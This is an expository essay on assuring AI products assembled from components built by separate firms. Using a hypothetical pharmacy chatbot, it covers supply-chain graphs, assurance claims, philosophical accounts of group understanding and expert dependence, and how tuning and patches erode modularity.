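# Understanding and assuring AI systems assembled from parts built by separate teams

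## What a composite AI system is and who sees which part of it

A composite AI system is an AI product or service that combines several models, tools and data sources. Each part that a team can build, test or replace separately is a component, and the party that joins the components and offers the result for use is the integrator. Research papers usually call these compound AI systems, a term that *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) traces to a blog post from Berkeley's AI research laboratory. The paper writes such a system as f(L, C, D), where L is the set of large language models (models that generate text piece by piece), C is the set of other components, and D is the design that connects everything. The formula does not show who built each part. One firm may supply a model in L, two others the parts in C, and a fourth may write D without seeing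 inside the parts it connects.

Builders accept this because a single model's knowledge stops at the date of its training, and using a strong model to answer easy questions is expensive. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) reports three case studies, on object detection, question answering and mathematics. The combined systems came within 2.5 to 4 percentage points of a single large model's accuracy, and they cut delay by up to 60% and cost by up to 71%.

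### A pharmacy service and its components

In a hypothetical example, firm E, the integrator, runs pharmacies and wants to answer customers' questions about medicines online. It buys access to firm A's general-purpose base model and to a version of it that firm B has fine-tuned on pharmacy questions. Firm C supplies a tool that looks up drug information, and firm D supplies a router that picks either A's model or B's version for each question.

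The Canadian retailer Loblaw launched one such service, a health chatbot, in September 2026, and it handled more than 100,000 questions in its first week, according to CP24's *Loblaw's PC Health launches chatbot as more people turn to AI* (2026). Mistakes in this field can injure people. UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study in which OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, gave a dangerously high drug dose and misread research.

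A **base model** is a model trained on a very large body of text. Training sets the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its output. Training costs so much that only a few organisations do it, and everyone else starts from their models, as Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) note in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*.

**Fine-tuning** continues the training on a smaller, specialised set of examples. B can change all the model's weights, or freeze them and train an **adapter**, a small set of extra weights added to the model. The best-known method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). An adapter works only with the exact base model it was trained on, and Cesarano and Monperrus warn that its behaviour on any other version is undefined. Chen and colleagues do not count fine-tuning alone as building a compound system, since it refines a model without joining it to anything, but it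 matters here because a second firm does it. That firm may not hold the weights. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes companies that build legal assistants by contributing their own legal data, while OpenAI supplies both the base model and the computers for fine-tuning. We assume that B likewise trains its adapter on A's servers.

**Retrieval** gives a model documents to work from. C cuts its drug leaflets into short passages, and a separate embedding model converts each into a vector, a list of numbers that places passages of similar meaning close together. When a question arrives, the tool converts it in the same way, measures the angle between its vector and every stored one, and returns the closest few passages. C can update the leaflets without anyone retraining a language model. But the stored vectors are valid only for the embedding model that produced them.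 If C changes that model without recomputing the vectors, the tool returns worse passages and gives no error message.

**Routers** differ mainly in when they act. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) divides them into those that pick a model from the question alone and those that wait for a first answer and judge whether it is good enough. Many are classifiers trained on records of how well each model handled past questions. D's router is one of these classifiers and uses only the question, which takes little compute when the pick is right but leaves no chance to correct a wrong one. Consumer products now commonly use routing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that sends most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model. Sood reported in *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter* (2026) that OpenAI's Dots assistants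 are to pick among several models for each task. In both cases, one company builds the router and the models, which is not true for E.

The remaining part is E's **own code**, which holds the standing instructions to the model, calls the other components in order and keeps the logs. It also contains the **guard filters**, which check what goes into the models and what comes out. A guard filter can block an answer, rewrite it or force another attempt, so the service customers use can behave quite differently from the model that A or B tested.

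### One question on its way through

Suppose a customer types: "I take lisinopril for my blood pressure. Can I have ibuprofen for my back?"

1. E's code receives the question, removes the customer's name and runs the input filter, which sends emergencies such as an overdose to a telephone line. This question passes.
2. E's code sends the text to D's router. The router returns a label, here "B", because the question names two drugs. Had the customer asked for "something for my back", the label might well have been "A".
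3. C's tool converts the question into a vector and returns, say, the five closest leaflet passages.
4. E's code fills in a template: its standing instructions, then the five passages, then the question. It sends the whole text to B's version, which runs on A's servers.
5. The model generates an answer. A's own baseline rules apply at this point too, and E cannot switch them off.
6. The output filter checks the answer, for instance for a dose above the leaflet's maximum.
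7. The customer reads the answer. E's log keeps the question, the label, the passages and the text.

Each handover happens at an interface, which consists of the agreed point where one component passes data to another and whatever the supplier promises about that data. The interfaces here pass on very little information. The router's label comes without a reason, and the five passages come without any sign that a sixth, more important one exists. Step 4 is also less transparent than it looks. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) describes a "prompt stack" in which the model provider, the application developer and the user each add instructions without a full view of the others'. An over-cautious answer about ibuprofen could come from A's rules, B's training examples or E's template, and a reader could not tell which from the text alone.

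### What each party can inspect, test, change and be told

Neumann and Singh (2026) write in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each party can usually see and control only the components it manages, and that typically nobody can observe all the components and their interactions. The table applies this to the pharmacy service, assuming that every supplier sells access to its product but keeps the internals private.

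| Party | Can inspect | Can test | Can change | Depends on others to be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, base model | Weights, training data, traffic on its own servers | The base model on any input | The base model, its baseline rules, the date an old version disappears | What E's service is for; which answers caused harm |
| B, fine-tuned version | Its own training examples | Its version against the base model, through queries | Its examples, and so the adapter | When A alters the base model; which questions the router sends; what passages come with them |
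| C, retrieval tool | Leaflets, index, ranking settings | Whether a sample question brings back the right passage | Leaflets, passage length, ranking | What customers really ask; how the models use the passages |
| D, router | Its code and training records | Its picks on sample questions | The routing rule | New versions of either model; which mistakes E considers serious |
| E, integrator | Its own code, filters and logs | Every component through queries, and the whole service | Its own code; its choice of suppliers | Training data, version changes, leaflet dates, the routing rule |

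E can test the most and inspect the least. A is in nearly the opposite position, since it holds the weights but may not know that a pharmacy uses them. Inspection also reveals less about some components than others. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish "symbolic" items, such as prompts and configuration files, whose behaviour a reader can work out from their contents, from "trained" ones, such as weights and adapters, whose behaviour nobody can infer by inspection alone. A's access to the weights is therefore less useful than its first cell suggests. A still has to run its model to find out what the model does, and it does so without C's passages or E's template.

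Open weights would change some of these entries. If A published its weights, B could examine them and keep a copy that A could not withdraw. But Neumann and Singh point out that the code around an open model can stay closed, and E would still learn nothing about D's routing rule. They add that what counts as a component depends on who is looking. To E, C's tool is a single component, but to C it is a whole application that contains an embedding model, quite possibly from another supplier.

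The last column is the easiest to change by contract. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) gives the example of a hospital buying a chatbot for its doctors. It advises the hospital to find out who created each model and which version it is getting, and to obtain two documents: the model card, which describes performance and intended use, and the bill of materials, an ingredients list. The chatbot normally uses a specialised medical model but silently falls back to a generic one when the medical model is unavailable. Once the hospital knows there are two models, it can forbid the silent switch and require a visible notice. E is in the same position. If B's version goes down and D's router sends everything to A's model, the answers will keep coming and look much the same. E's log would record a run of "A" labels, which helps only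 if somebody has told E that a fallback exists. Whether anyone has to tell E depends on its contracts and, in places, on legal duties.

### The supply chain as a directed graph

The table describes each party separately. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) uses a directed graph to show how their products depend on one another. Each node is a component, and an edge, drawn as an arrow, runs from one component to another when a builder used the first to obtain the second. The first component is then upstream of the second and is its parent. If a chain of arrows leads from u to v, u is an ancestor of v and v is a descendant of u. The paper writes h_v for the operation that produces v from its parents.

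In the pharmacy service, call A's base model *a*, B's training examples *t*, B's version *b*, the leaflets *l*, C's tool *c*, D's router *r* and the finished service *s*. The arrows are:

- *a* → *b* and *t* → *b*, because B trained its adapter on top of *a* with the examples in *t*
- *l* → *c*, because C built its index from the leaflets
- *a* → *r* and *b* → *r*, because D trained its router on records of both models' answers
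- *a*, *b*, *c* and *r* → *s*

The service has four parents and six ancestors. In symbols, b = h_b(a, t) and s = h_s(a, b, c, r), and E controls only the operation h_s. Unlike the list of suppliers, the arrows show that A's model reaches the service along four paths: directly, through B's version, through the router, and through B's version and then the router. When A changes *a*, both possible answers may change and the router's training records may become out of date.

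Hopkins and colleagues use the graph to define dispersed control. A component v has dispersed control at distance m when its ancestors within m arrows can change in a way that no adjustment of h_v can undo. E is in this position at distance one, because A can replace its model overnight and E cannot get the old model back by rewriting its template. Cesarano and Monperrus describe how GPT-4 fell from 84% to 51% correct on a test of spotting prime numbers over three months. OpenAI published no record of changes, and customers could not select the earlier version. The graph also provides a measure of how far a party can see, which is the number of arrows back that it knows about. E knows only its direct suppliers, so if B wrote its examples from the same leaflets that C indexes, an arrow runs from *l* to *t* and E's service contains an interaction hidden from E.

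Hopkins and colleagues analyze only models and datasets, so this picture goes beyond their scheme by including the retrieval tool, the router and the finished service. Its arrows also show only that one part depends on another, not how strongly or when. B used *a* once, in training, while E uses it thousands of times a day, but the two arrows look the same.

### How large these supply chains are

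Nobody has a full map of the AI supply chain. The largest attempt so far is *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, in which Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) draw a graph with organisations rather than components as nodes. They started from 36 large model providers, ran Google searches on each for every month from November 2022, and used a language model to extract relationships from the pages they found. By October 2026 they had over 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations. After they dropped organisations that appeared fewer than three times and cleaned up the rest, 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links remained.

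Those totals include investments, partnerships and regulation as well as supply. When Cen and colleagues keep only established links in which one company provides something to another, 1,705 companies are left, and the best-connected tenth accounts for 79% of the links' total weight. That suggests many services share a few suppliers, but the search started from big model providers, which biases the results towards showing them at the centre.

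Coverage is the main weakness, as Cen and colleagues acknowledge. They searched only public pages, in English and from a single location, San Francisco, so private deals and paywalled reports are missing. A contract between a pharmacy chain and a small router company is the sort of link this search would miss. About 80% of the links, counted month by month, rest on a single document. Accuracy looks better. Of 50 relationships they checked by hand, 45 were right in every field, four had sources they could no longer check, and one had the wrong status.

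The number of components is larger still. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, holds more than two million of them. It also cites earlier work that found the dependencies between models often implicit and poorly tracked. AI systems depend on ordinary software too. Cesarano and Monperrus traced every package used by 48 open-source projects that AI builders commonly rely on, and found 11,508 packages with roughly 392 million lines of code, which is too much for E's engineers to read in full.

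### Claims, evidence and cases

E still has to tell its customers, its insurers and perhaps a regulator something about the service. An assurance claim is a stated property of a system, in a stated setting, that someone vouches for. A usable claim might be that, when adults ask about medicines on E's list, at most one answer in 10,000 gives a dose above the leaflet's maximum, for the component versions in use on a given date. "The service is safe" is too vague. Evidence is anything that bears on whether the claim is true, such as test results, logs, a mathematical proof or a supplier's documents. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by that evidence, that the claim is true. Suppose E has A's benchmark scores, B's results on 2,000 pharmacy questions and C's figures for how often its tool finds the right leaflet. E has evidence but not yet an assurance case, because B ran its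 questions without C's passages in the prompt, and E still needs a reason to think that B's results hold when those passages are included.

A, B, C, D and E each know a different part of the pharmacy service. This raises the questions of who, if anyone, understands the whole service, and what could justify a claim about the whole when the party making the claim cannot see inside most of the parts.

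## Can a group understand a system that none of its members understands?

Suppose E's pharmacy service stops warning customers who ask about taking ibuprofen with blood-pressure medicines that it can weaken some of them and strain the kidneys. The problem starts when C halves the length of its leaflet passages to make searches more precise. The warning used to share a passage with the dose. It now has its own passage, which C's tool ranks seventh, and the tool returns only five. B trained its version to answer strictly from the passages it receives, so it omits the warning. A's base model would have added the warning from general training, but D's router sends questions that name two drugs to B's version. Customers get a fluent answer with the right dose and no warning, even though every component works as its builder intended.

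E can see the bad answers. Whether E, or anyone else, understands the service well enough to explain them depends on what understanding is.

### What understanding adds to knowing, predicting and operating

E's staff could know the name and version of every component and still not know why the warning vanished. An analyst who noticed in the logs that answers about two drugs now lack warnings could forecast next week's failures without knowing the cause. The staff could also operate the service for years without understanding it, restarting it when it stalls and changing versions when a supplier tells them to.

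Someone who understands the service can also say what would change if a part changed, and why. For the missing warning, that person could say:

- If C went back to longer passages, the warning would return, because it would share a passage with the dose again.
- If D sent these questions to A's model, the warning would return, because A's model draws on its training as well as on the passages.
- If B added training examples that mention well-known risks even when the passages omit them, the warning would probably return despite the short passages.

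E can work out some of this alone. It can paste the old, longer passage into a prompt by hand, or send the question straight to A's model, and see the warning come back. These tests show E what would change, but E needs C, A and B to explain why.

Philosophers give such what-if questions a prominent place, though they define understanding differently. Boyd (2021), in *Group Understanding*, sets out three minimal conditions for understanding something. A person must represent the thing and the reasons for it, the representation must be accurate, and the person must grasp how the two are connected. Grasping is the disputed part. Boyd reports that the philosopher Alison Hills treats it as a set of abilities, such as following someone else's explanation, giving one in your own words, and drawing the right conclusion about a similar but not identical case.

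In *Collective Understanding*, Delarivière (2020) defines understanding something as having enough of the abilities appropriate to it. A student who has only memorised the answers, for example, lacks the ability to answer different questions. Delarivière argues that nobody can look into another person's mind, and that even if we could, we would identify the mental states that count as understanding by what they allowed the person to do. This definition is easier to apply to groups, because a group can have abilities whether or not it has anything like a mind.

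On the definition in Malfatti's *Understanding phenomena* (2022), understanding requires more than ability. A person understands something by reasonably endorsing an adequate and intelligible "epistemic mediator" that accounts for it, such as a theory, model or map. A mediator is adequate if a suitably prepared user can get accurate information from it. Endorsing it means treating it as good enough for finding out the truth, rather than playing along with it for some other purpose.

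Malfatti doubts that understanding always needs explanation. A city map gives some understanding of the city even though it does not show why the road to the station is so twisty. The directed graph of E's supply chain is a map in this sense. It would help E decide to telephone C, but it does not show why shorter passages caused the service to lose a warning, so E could not pass the what-if test with the graph alone.

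### The argument that no builder understands the service

The case against any builder's understanding has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To understand a composite system, a person must grasp how its components affect one another.
2. Each builder sees only some of those effects.
3. So no builder understands the composite system.

The conclusion follows if premise 1 requires a person to grasp all of the effects, but by that standard hardly anyone understands anything complicated. If premise 1 requires a person to grasp only enough of them, the conclusion does not follow, because a builder who sees some of the effects may see enough.

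The second reading is closer to how philosophers treat understanding. Boyd holds that understanding comes in degrees and grows as a person has more of the reasons and the connections between them. Malfatti sets a threshold for minimal understanding, above which understanding can improve. In *Do Scientific Communities Understand?*, Khalifa and Goldberg give the example of a person who knows one cause of a house fire and then discovers a second. She already had some understanding of the fire, and the discovery improved it. Khalifa and Goldberg hold that how much is enough depends on the context, and they expect more from a scientist than from a layperson.

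Likewise, E needs a more detailed understanding for some tasks than for others. To restore the warning tonight, E needs to know only that A's model includes it and that E's code can ignore the router's label. To promise that no warning will vanish when C next changes how it splits its leaflets, E needs to know how B's version treats missing information and which other warnings share a passage with a dose.

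Read this way, Premise 1 is well supported. The warning is missing because of how C's passages affect B's version, and someone who studied either component alone would miss this effect. (Whether anyone can understand the components one at a time is a separate question about modularity.) Premise 2 is true of the pharmacy service, but it reflects the firms' contracts more than the limits of what their staff can understand, and new contracts could make it false. It also understates what E can learn by running the whole service and swapping one part at a time, even though E cannot see the inner workings behind the effects it finds.

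So the argument supports only the narrower conclusion that no single builder understands the service well enough to predict how another firm's next change would affect it. This does not show that *nobody* understands the service, unless only individuals can understand things.

### Counting the members who understand

People credit groups with understanding when they say that a laboratory understands a disease, or when they go to a group for an explanation. Groups also succeed at tasks that seem to require understanding. Boyd borrows an example from Edward Hutchins's study of the USS Palau, a navy ship. After a serious malfunction, its crew brought it safely to anchor, which no one on the bridge could have done alone.

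On the simplest account of group understanding, a group understands something if and only if all or most of its members do. Boyd calls this the deflationary account, and Malfatti calls it the summative account. Boyd finds two problems with it.

The first problem is that members can understand the same thing for different reasons. In Boyd's example, Celine and Tamika are historians of Rome who disagree about why the empire fell. Celine blames barbarian invasions and Tamika blames corrupt government, and in the example either cause alone would have been enough. Both historians understand the fall to a degree, but as a pair they cannot agree on an explanation, and anyone who consulted them would come away confused. Boyd calls this the problem of different bases, and concludes that the pair lacks an understanding that both its members have.

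The other problem is how to add up the members' views. Suppose that B, C and E hold these opinions about the missing warning:

| Firm | The warning vanished | Shorter passages are a cause | B's training is a cause | The two causes together explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| C | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| E | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

B blames only C, C blames only B, and E correctly blames both. If the firms vote on each cause separately, they accept both and so, it seems, the full explanation, but if they vote on the full explanation itself, they reject it by two to one. Boyd adapts this puzzle from the philosopher Philip Pettit and does not claim that it is insoluble. But a summative account has to choose a way of voting, and whether the group understands can depend on that choice.

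### Understanding spread across several people

On Boyd's inflationary account, which others call non-summative, a group's understanding does not depend solely on whether its members understand. But it is hard to see how a group could grasp a connection that none of its members grasps.

Boyd compares a group's understanding to a physical grasp. Suppose a man has fallen into a fast river, and it takes four friends on the bank, holding a rope together, to pull him out. Boyd suggests that a group grasps an explanation in the same way, when its members have the pieces between them and rely on one another to put them to use. Each member must recognise that they are contributing to a shared goal and could not reach it alone. The reliance must also be mutual. If one of the four is a bodybuilder who does all the pulling while the others pretend, only the bodybuilder is grasping the rope.

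Boyd then compares two car repair shops with equally skilled specialists. In one, the mechanics trust one another and pass each car along in an agreed order. In the other, they distrust one another, recheck each other's work and barely talk. Both shops fix most cars. Suppose a car has a noise caused by its brakes and wheel alignment together. Both shops may get rid of the noise, but only the cooperative one could tell the owner what caused it or warn that it might recur. Boyd concludes that the cooperative shop has understanding the other lacks, even if no mechanic there knows much about the others' specialisms. In large organisations, not everyone has to rely on everyone else directly, as long as small teams rely on one another.

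An obvious objection is that the shop produces understanding but does not possess it. Boyd replies that something must possess it, and since no single mechanic does, the shop must. That reply assumes that there is one complete understanding to possess, when there might just be several partial ones that fit together well. Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, attacks the same kind of inference. A person who lifts a piano alone is the agent who lifted it, but it does not follow that a group that lifts one is a further agent. For "they lifted the piano" to be true, it is enough that several people each contributed. Ludwig accepts that a group mind is possible in principle, but denies that joint problem-solving is evidence of one.

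Malfatti describes a different kind of case, in which a school's science teachers form a group to answer pupils' questions about climate change. They study the theory of man-made warming until they can explain it, apply it and draw conclusions from it. All of them privately reject the theory, but as a group they endorse it because they think the group should follow the scientific community. Malfatti concludes that the group understands climate change but its members do not, since they only act as if they accept the theory that the group endorses.

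The example of the teachers is of limited help with the pharmacy service because, as Malfatti concedes in a note, every teacher grasps the theory and lacks only the commitment to it. The five firms, by contrast, would endorse a correct explanation of the missing warning, but none of them has one. Malfatti replies that one could change the story so that the group has abilities its members lack, which would make it similar to Boyd's repair shop.

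Delarivière asks when saying that a group understands something is more than shorthand for a claim about its members. Suppose a class of randomly chosen people takes one exam together, each adding their own answers. Many answers are right, but they do not read like one person's work, and nobody could predict the next answer by treating the class as a single thinker. If the class instead writes down whatever most members agree on, the answers become coherent, but "the class thinks" still just means "most members think". Now suppose each inhabitant of a planet acts as one neuron in an expert's brain. The planet could pass the exam without its inhabitants' own opinions about the questions directly affecting the answers. Delarivière holds that the planet itself understands, because its behaviour follows a pattern that cannot be straightforwardly translated into its members' beliefs. Delarivière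 leaves open whether any real group meets this standard.

This standard fits poorly with assurance. If the five firms investigate the fault properly, their minutes will record that C supplied the passage lengths, B the training rule and E the link between them. Anyone could then trace the explanation to the people who contributed to it, so "the firms understand" would seem to be shorthand for what those people contributed. An explanation that nobody could trace would more easily count as the group's own, but an auditor would trust it less.

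### When talk of group understanding is loose talk

Khalifa and Goldberg think we don't need to treat groups as subjects that understand things, a view they call fictionalism. On this view, saying that the neuroscience community understands how hunger affects aggression is a convenient but imprecise way of saying that at least one neuroscientist understands it, partly thanks to the community, and has communicated it in the way the community expects. They offer this as a recommendation for how people should use such sentences, not as a description of how people already use them.

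Their main example shows how much one person can understand with other people's help. A review article explains hunger's effect on aggression in a single paragraph, which draws on 12 publications by 67 co-authors. Those scientists supplied findings, methods and reasons to take some explanations seriously, and manufacturers supplied instruments. None of this requires a group mind. Charles may know the temperature of his living room partly because a company made his thermometer, but that doesn't mean Charles and the company know it collectively. Similarly, a laboratory team doesn't know a fluid's temperature just because a thermometer posts its readings on a website that nobody visits.

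Fictionalism can also require very little for a group to count as understanding something. Khalifa and Goldberg accept the sentence "The astronomy community understood planetary orbits in 1543" because Copernicus published his theory that year, even though most of his colleagues rejected it. A regulator who was told that "the firms understand the service" would take this to mean more than that one engineer had written a correct report and the others had dismissed it. Khalifa and Goldberg limit their discussion to whole scientific communities, so applying their view to five firms stretches it.

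The unread website raises the question of when stored information counts as a group's knowledge. Hiller and Randall (2022), in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, argue that the answer depends on how the group organises itself. They discuss a police force in which one officer knows that a boy is missing, another knows what he was wearing, and a third has seen a child in those clothes. The force could work out where the boy was seen, but it does not know, because nothing brings the three facts together. If every officer files reports to a central system that matches the reports and prints an alert, Hiller and Randall say that the force knows even before anyone reads the alert. Khalifa and Goldberg's treatment of the website suggests instead that unread information does not count.

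It is also easier for a group to know facts than to understand something. In another of Hiller and Randall's examples, 1,000 people each memorise 1,000 digits of pi and keep a list of who comes after whom. Together they might be said to know a million digits. Understanding the missing warning is harder because the group must grasp how one part affects another, which joining strings of digits doesn't require.

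### Relying on experts whom nobody at E can check

However the dispute about groups turns out, E will have to believe many things on its suppliers' word. Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) defends this sort of belief. A layperson may not have done the research behind a claim, and may be unable to do it, judge it or even understand it. The layperson can still have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for the claim, and Hardwig thinks this is enough to make the belief rational. If people had to check everything for themselves, their beliefs would be crude and poorly tested. They would also become less rational as their society learned more, since each of them could check a smaller share of that knowledge.

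Hardwig holds that the layperson in this position has no evidence for the claim itself, only evidence that the expert knows the subject. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, agrees that experts depend on one another but rejects this account of the layperson's evidence. E doesn't need to settle the disagreement, because on either view its reasons are only as good as the supplier's.

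E may have trouble meeting two of Hardwig's conditions. First, a layperson must be able to find out who the experts are, and E cannot consult the supplier of C's embedding model if it does not know that C has one. Second, a chain of people relying on one another must end with somebody who has the evidence. For a claim about A's model alone, the chain ends at A. For the claim that at most one answer in 10,000 gives too high a dose, E can get a well-founded statement from each of the four suppliers about its own part and still not reach anyone who has studied the assembled service. E must either study the assembled service or find someone who has, which could be a group. *Group agency and epistemic dependency* argues that an individual can rely on a group as a source in much the way that Hardwig's layperson relies on an expert.

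Even A's engineers are limited in how well they can understand their own model. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that matter for knowledge. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all those elements. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, whose calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to follow in practice. A large language model's calculations seem to fit this description too.

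E is unaware of C's passage length only because C has not mentioned it, and C could fix that with one email. But the five firms could not follow every calculation in A's model even if they all met. Sharing information therefore removes only some of E's ignorance. When a question is passed from expert to expert until it reaches A, A's engineers can offer only test results, because they cannot work out the answer from the model's weights.

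The remaining opacity may not matter for every purpose. Humphreys notes that a step in a mathematical proof can be essential for one reader and trivial for another, and that which elements matter depends on the process. If B's version reliably answers only from its passages, E can use that regularity to explain the missing warning without following the individual multiplications. B has to test how reliable the regularity is. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, considers Humphreys's definition too narrow, but the difference between what a supplier has not disclosed and what nobody can follow does not depend on the definition's exact wording.

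### Shared logs or invoices

Suppose the five firms could work together in one of two ways. In the shared-log version, they all send records to a common store under the same question number, and their engineers meet after each fault until they can explain it. In the invoice version, they exchange only invoices and interface documents. When E complains about the missing warning, C correctly replies that its tool returned five relevant passages, as agreed, and B correctly replies that its version used them faithfully.

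The table shows whether the five firms, as a group, understand why the warning vanished.

| Account | Shared logs and meetings | Invoices and interface documents |
|---|---|---|
| Summative | Yes, once most of the firms can explain the fault | No |
| Boyd's non-summative account | Yes, if the firms have the pieces between them and rely on one another to use them | No, because they share no aim of explaining faults |
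| Malfatti | Yes, if they jointly stand by an accurate explanation and can reason from it | No, because they have no joint explanation |
| Delarivière | They have the abilities, but talk of the group is probably shorthand for its members | No, their replies resemble the exam paper with everyone's separate answers |
| Khalifa and Goldberg | Loosely speaking, if at least one engineer understands it thanks to the others and reports it | No, unless an engineer manages to work it out from the documents and reports it |

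Hiller and Randall's account is about knowledge, so it covers only the facts behind the explanation. On their account, the firms collectively know those facts in the shared-log version if the store brings the related records together. The firms do not collectively know them in the invoice version, even though every fact is on file somewhere.

The accounts nearly agree about the invoice version. Trade between the firms is not enough for group understanding, even though each firm depends on the others for its income, because the reliance Boyd requires must aim at a common explanation and nobody in this version is looking for one. The accounts disagree about the shared-log version, mainly over who has the understanding, but that matters less to E than whether the meetings take place.

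The disagreement matters in practice when no single engineer can give the whole explanation. On Boyd's account, the firms may still understand the fault together, while Khalifa and Goldberg would require at least one person who understands it. Boyd's version could be enough for E if it can bring the engineers together whenever a regulator asks a follow-up question, but E would then have to consider what happens when D's contract ends. Just as the pi memorisers would lose their million digits if somebody destroyed the list, five firms could lose an explanation if it depended on one person's memory of who knew what. A written explanation that a newcomer can test against the what-if questions is safer.

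E might not need to understand the service to support some claims. With every component fixed, it could test a large sample of answers from the assembled service and report how many gave too high a dose, without anyone knowing why. But the claim would cover only those component versions and the kind of question tested. When C re-cuts its leaflets, E must either test again or have a reason to think the old result still holds. That reason has to come from someone who can say what C's change does to B's answers.

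The shared-log version does not guarantee that E will have such a reason. In the meetings after each fault, the teams explain faults that have already reached customers, but an assurance claim is mostly about answers the service has yet to give. C would have to tell the others before it shortened the passages, and B would have to know its own version well enough to object.

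## Modularity and entanglement: whether the parts can be understood one at a time

The five firms could skip most of their meetings if each could study its own component alone and its findings still held after E assembled the service. A system that allows this is modular, meaning that each part affects the others only through its interface, and the interface's description covers everything about the part that matters to them. A team can then study, repair or replace one part without looking inside the rest.

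*Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (Lenhard, 2016) retells Herbert Simon's parable of two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Their watches have 1,000 pieces each, and whenever the telephone rings, whatever they are assembling falls apart. Tempus adds the pieces one by one. Hora builds stable groups of ten pieces, joins ten groups into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch. If the telephone interrupts one step in 100, Tempus finishes a watch without interruption about once in 23,000 attempts (0.99^1000), while Hora finishes a group of ten about nine times in ten (0.99^10) and never loses more than ten steps' work.

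Modularity helps engineers check a system as well as build it. Lenhard notes that under the standard guidelines for validating simulations, engineers check each module separately and then join the modules in a controlled way. This saves work only if what they learned about each module stays true after they join it to the others.

Entanglement is the opposite of modularity. Components are entangled when nobody can judge or change the effect of one without considering the others. The missing ibuprofen warning is an example, because it came from the combination of C's short passages and B's training.

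### How tuning and patches wear modularity away

Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, argue that entanglement makes complex simulations extremely difficult or even impossible to understand part by part. Their main example is the global climate model, which resembles E's service in that separate groups of specialists build its parts, such as the atmosphere, the oceans, the ice and the clouds. They point to three features of these models:

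- The parts influence one another continuously while the simulation runs, so the output comes from their interaction and not from combining finished results. Lenhard and Winsberg call this fuzzy modularity.
- Programmers add kludges, botched-together pieces of code that make the present model work but may not work in any other.
- Later parts come to depend on earlier ones, kludges included, which makes the earlier ones hard to remove. The philosopher William Wimsatt's term for this is generative entrenchment.

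As a result, Lenhard and Winsberg argue, modellers lack *analytic understanding*, meaning they cannot say how far each part contributes to the model's successes and failures. A test counts for or against the model as a whole, a view known as confirmation holism. As evidence, they cite projects that ran many climate models under the same conditions, partly to trace errors to parts. The 1998 review of one such project, which involved 31 modelling groups, reported that some errors remained unexplained, and later projects postponed or largely dropped the aim of tracing errors to parts.

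Lenhard explains how the erosion happens. A climate model divides the world into grid cells, and clouds are too small for it to simulate directly. Modellers represent their overall effect with a *parameterization*, a simplified sub-model with adjustable numbers. One number might control how much moisture the air takes up. Often nobody can measure the right value, so modellers tune it by trying several and keeping the one that brings the whole model's cloud cover and rainfall closest to observations. Because the rest of the model also contains errors, the chosen value partly compensates for them. A cloud parameterization typically has more than two dozen such numbers, most without a clear physical meaning.

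A familiar worry is that modules may behave unexpectedly once joined, even if each passed its own tests. Lenhard goes further and claims that a tuned module cannot be tested on its own, because there is nothing to test without its tuned values, and those values make sense only inside the model for which they were chosen.

Kludges have a similar effect, and Lenhard's examples of them involve code from other groups. Chemical engineers at one laboratory built a simulation around proprietary software that they knew was faulty but could not open, so they changed their own code to offset the faults. Hurricane researchers often take a general atmospheric model from a large centre, without knowing exactly how the centre tuned it, and add corrections for its unwanted behaviour. Lenhard does not think this is inevitable in principle, since programmers could keep their code clean, but deadlines and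 budgets lead them to make repairs instead.

E is under the same pressure. Its quickest fix for the missing warning is to add a line to its template telling the model to mention kidney risk whenever a customer asks about ibuprofen. The line works, but a year later nobody remembers why it is there. If C then restores the long passages, customers get the warning twice. If E removes the line while tidying the template and the passages are still short, the warning disappears again.

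Fuzzy modularity is less of a problem for E. The parts of a climate model interact at every step of the simulation, but a customer's question goes through E's service once, in a fixed order, and every component produces a finished result that E can record. E can therefore replace C's passages with better ones and leave everything else unchanged.

### Errors that climate scientists traced anyway

Climate scientists have traced errors even without this advantage. O'Loughlin's *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons* describes a case at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, where scientists found that their model's surface temperatures were too high after they gave it new emissions data. They ran the model nearly 300 times in different configurations and concluded that the main cause was the part that produces clouds, which responds to particles in the air.

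Gleckler and colleagues studied 15 models in 1995. The results of some implied that ocean heat flowed north across much of the Southern Hemisphere, which is the wrong direction. They suspected the clouds, so they ran the same kind of what-if test as in the missing-warning example, replacing the models' cloud effects with values based on observations and recalculating. The implied flow then ran in the right direction.

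Lenhard and Winsberg could reply that such tests implicate the clouds only in combination with everything else, and do not show whether the clouds account for all of the problem or half of it. O'Loughlin answers that no evidence could count as a diagnosis by this standard, and that Lenhard and Winsberg's own use of the record of past projects would then be pointless.

The objection matters little for repairs, because E can fix a fault without dividing the blame for it. It matters more if B and C are arguing over who should pay for the repair.

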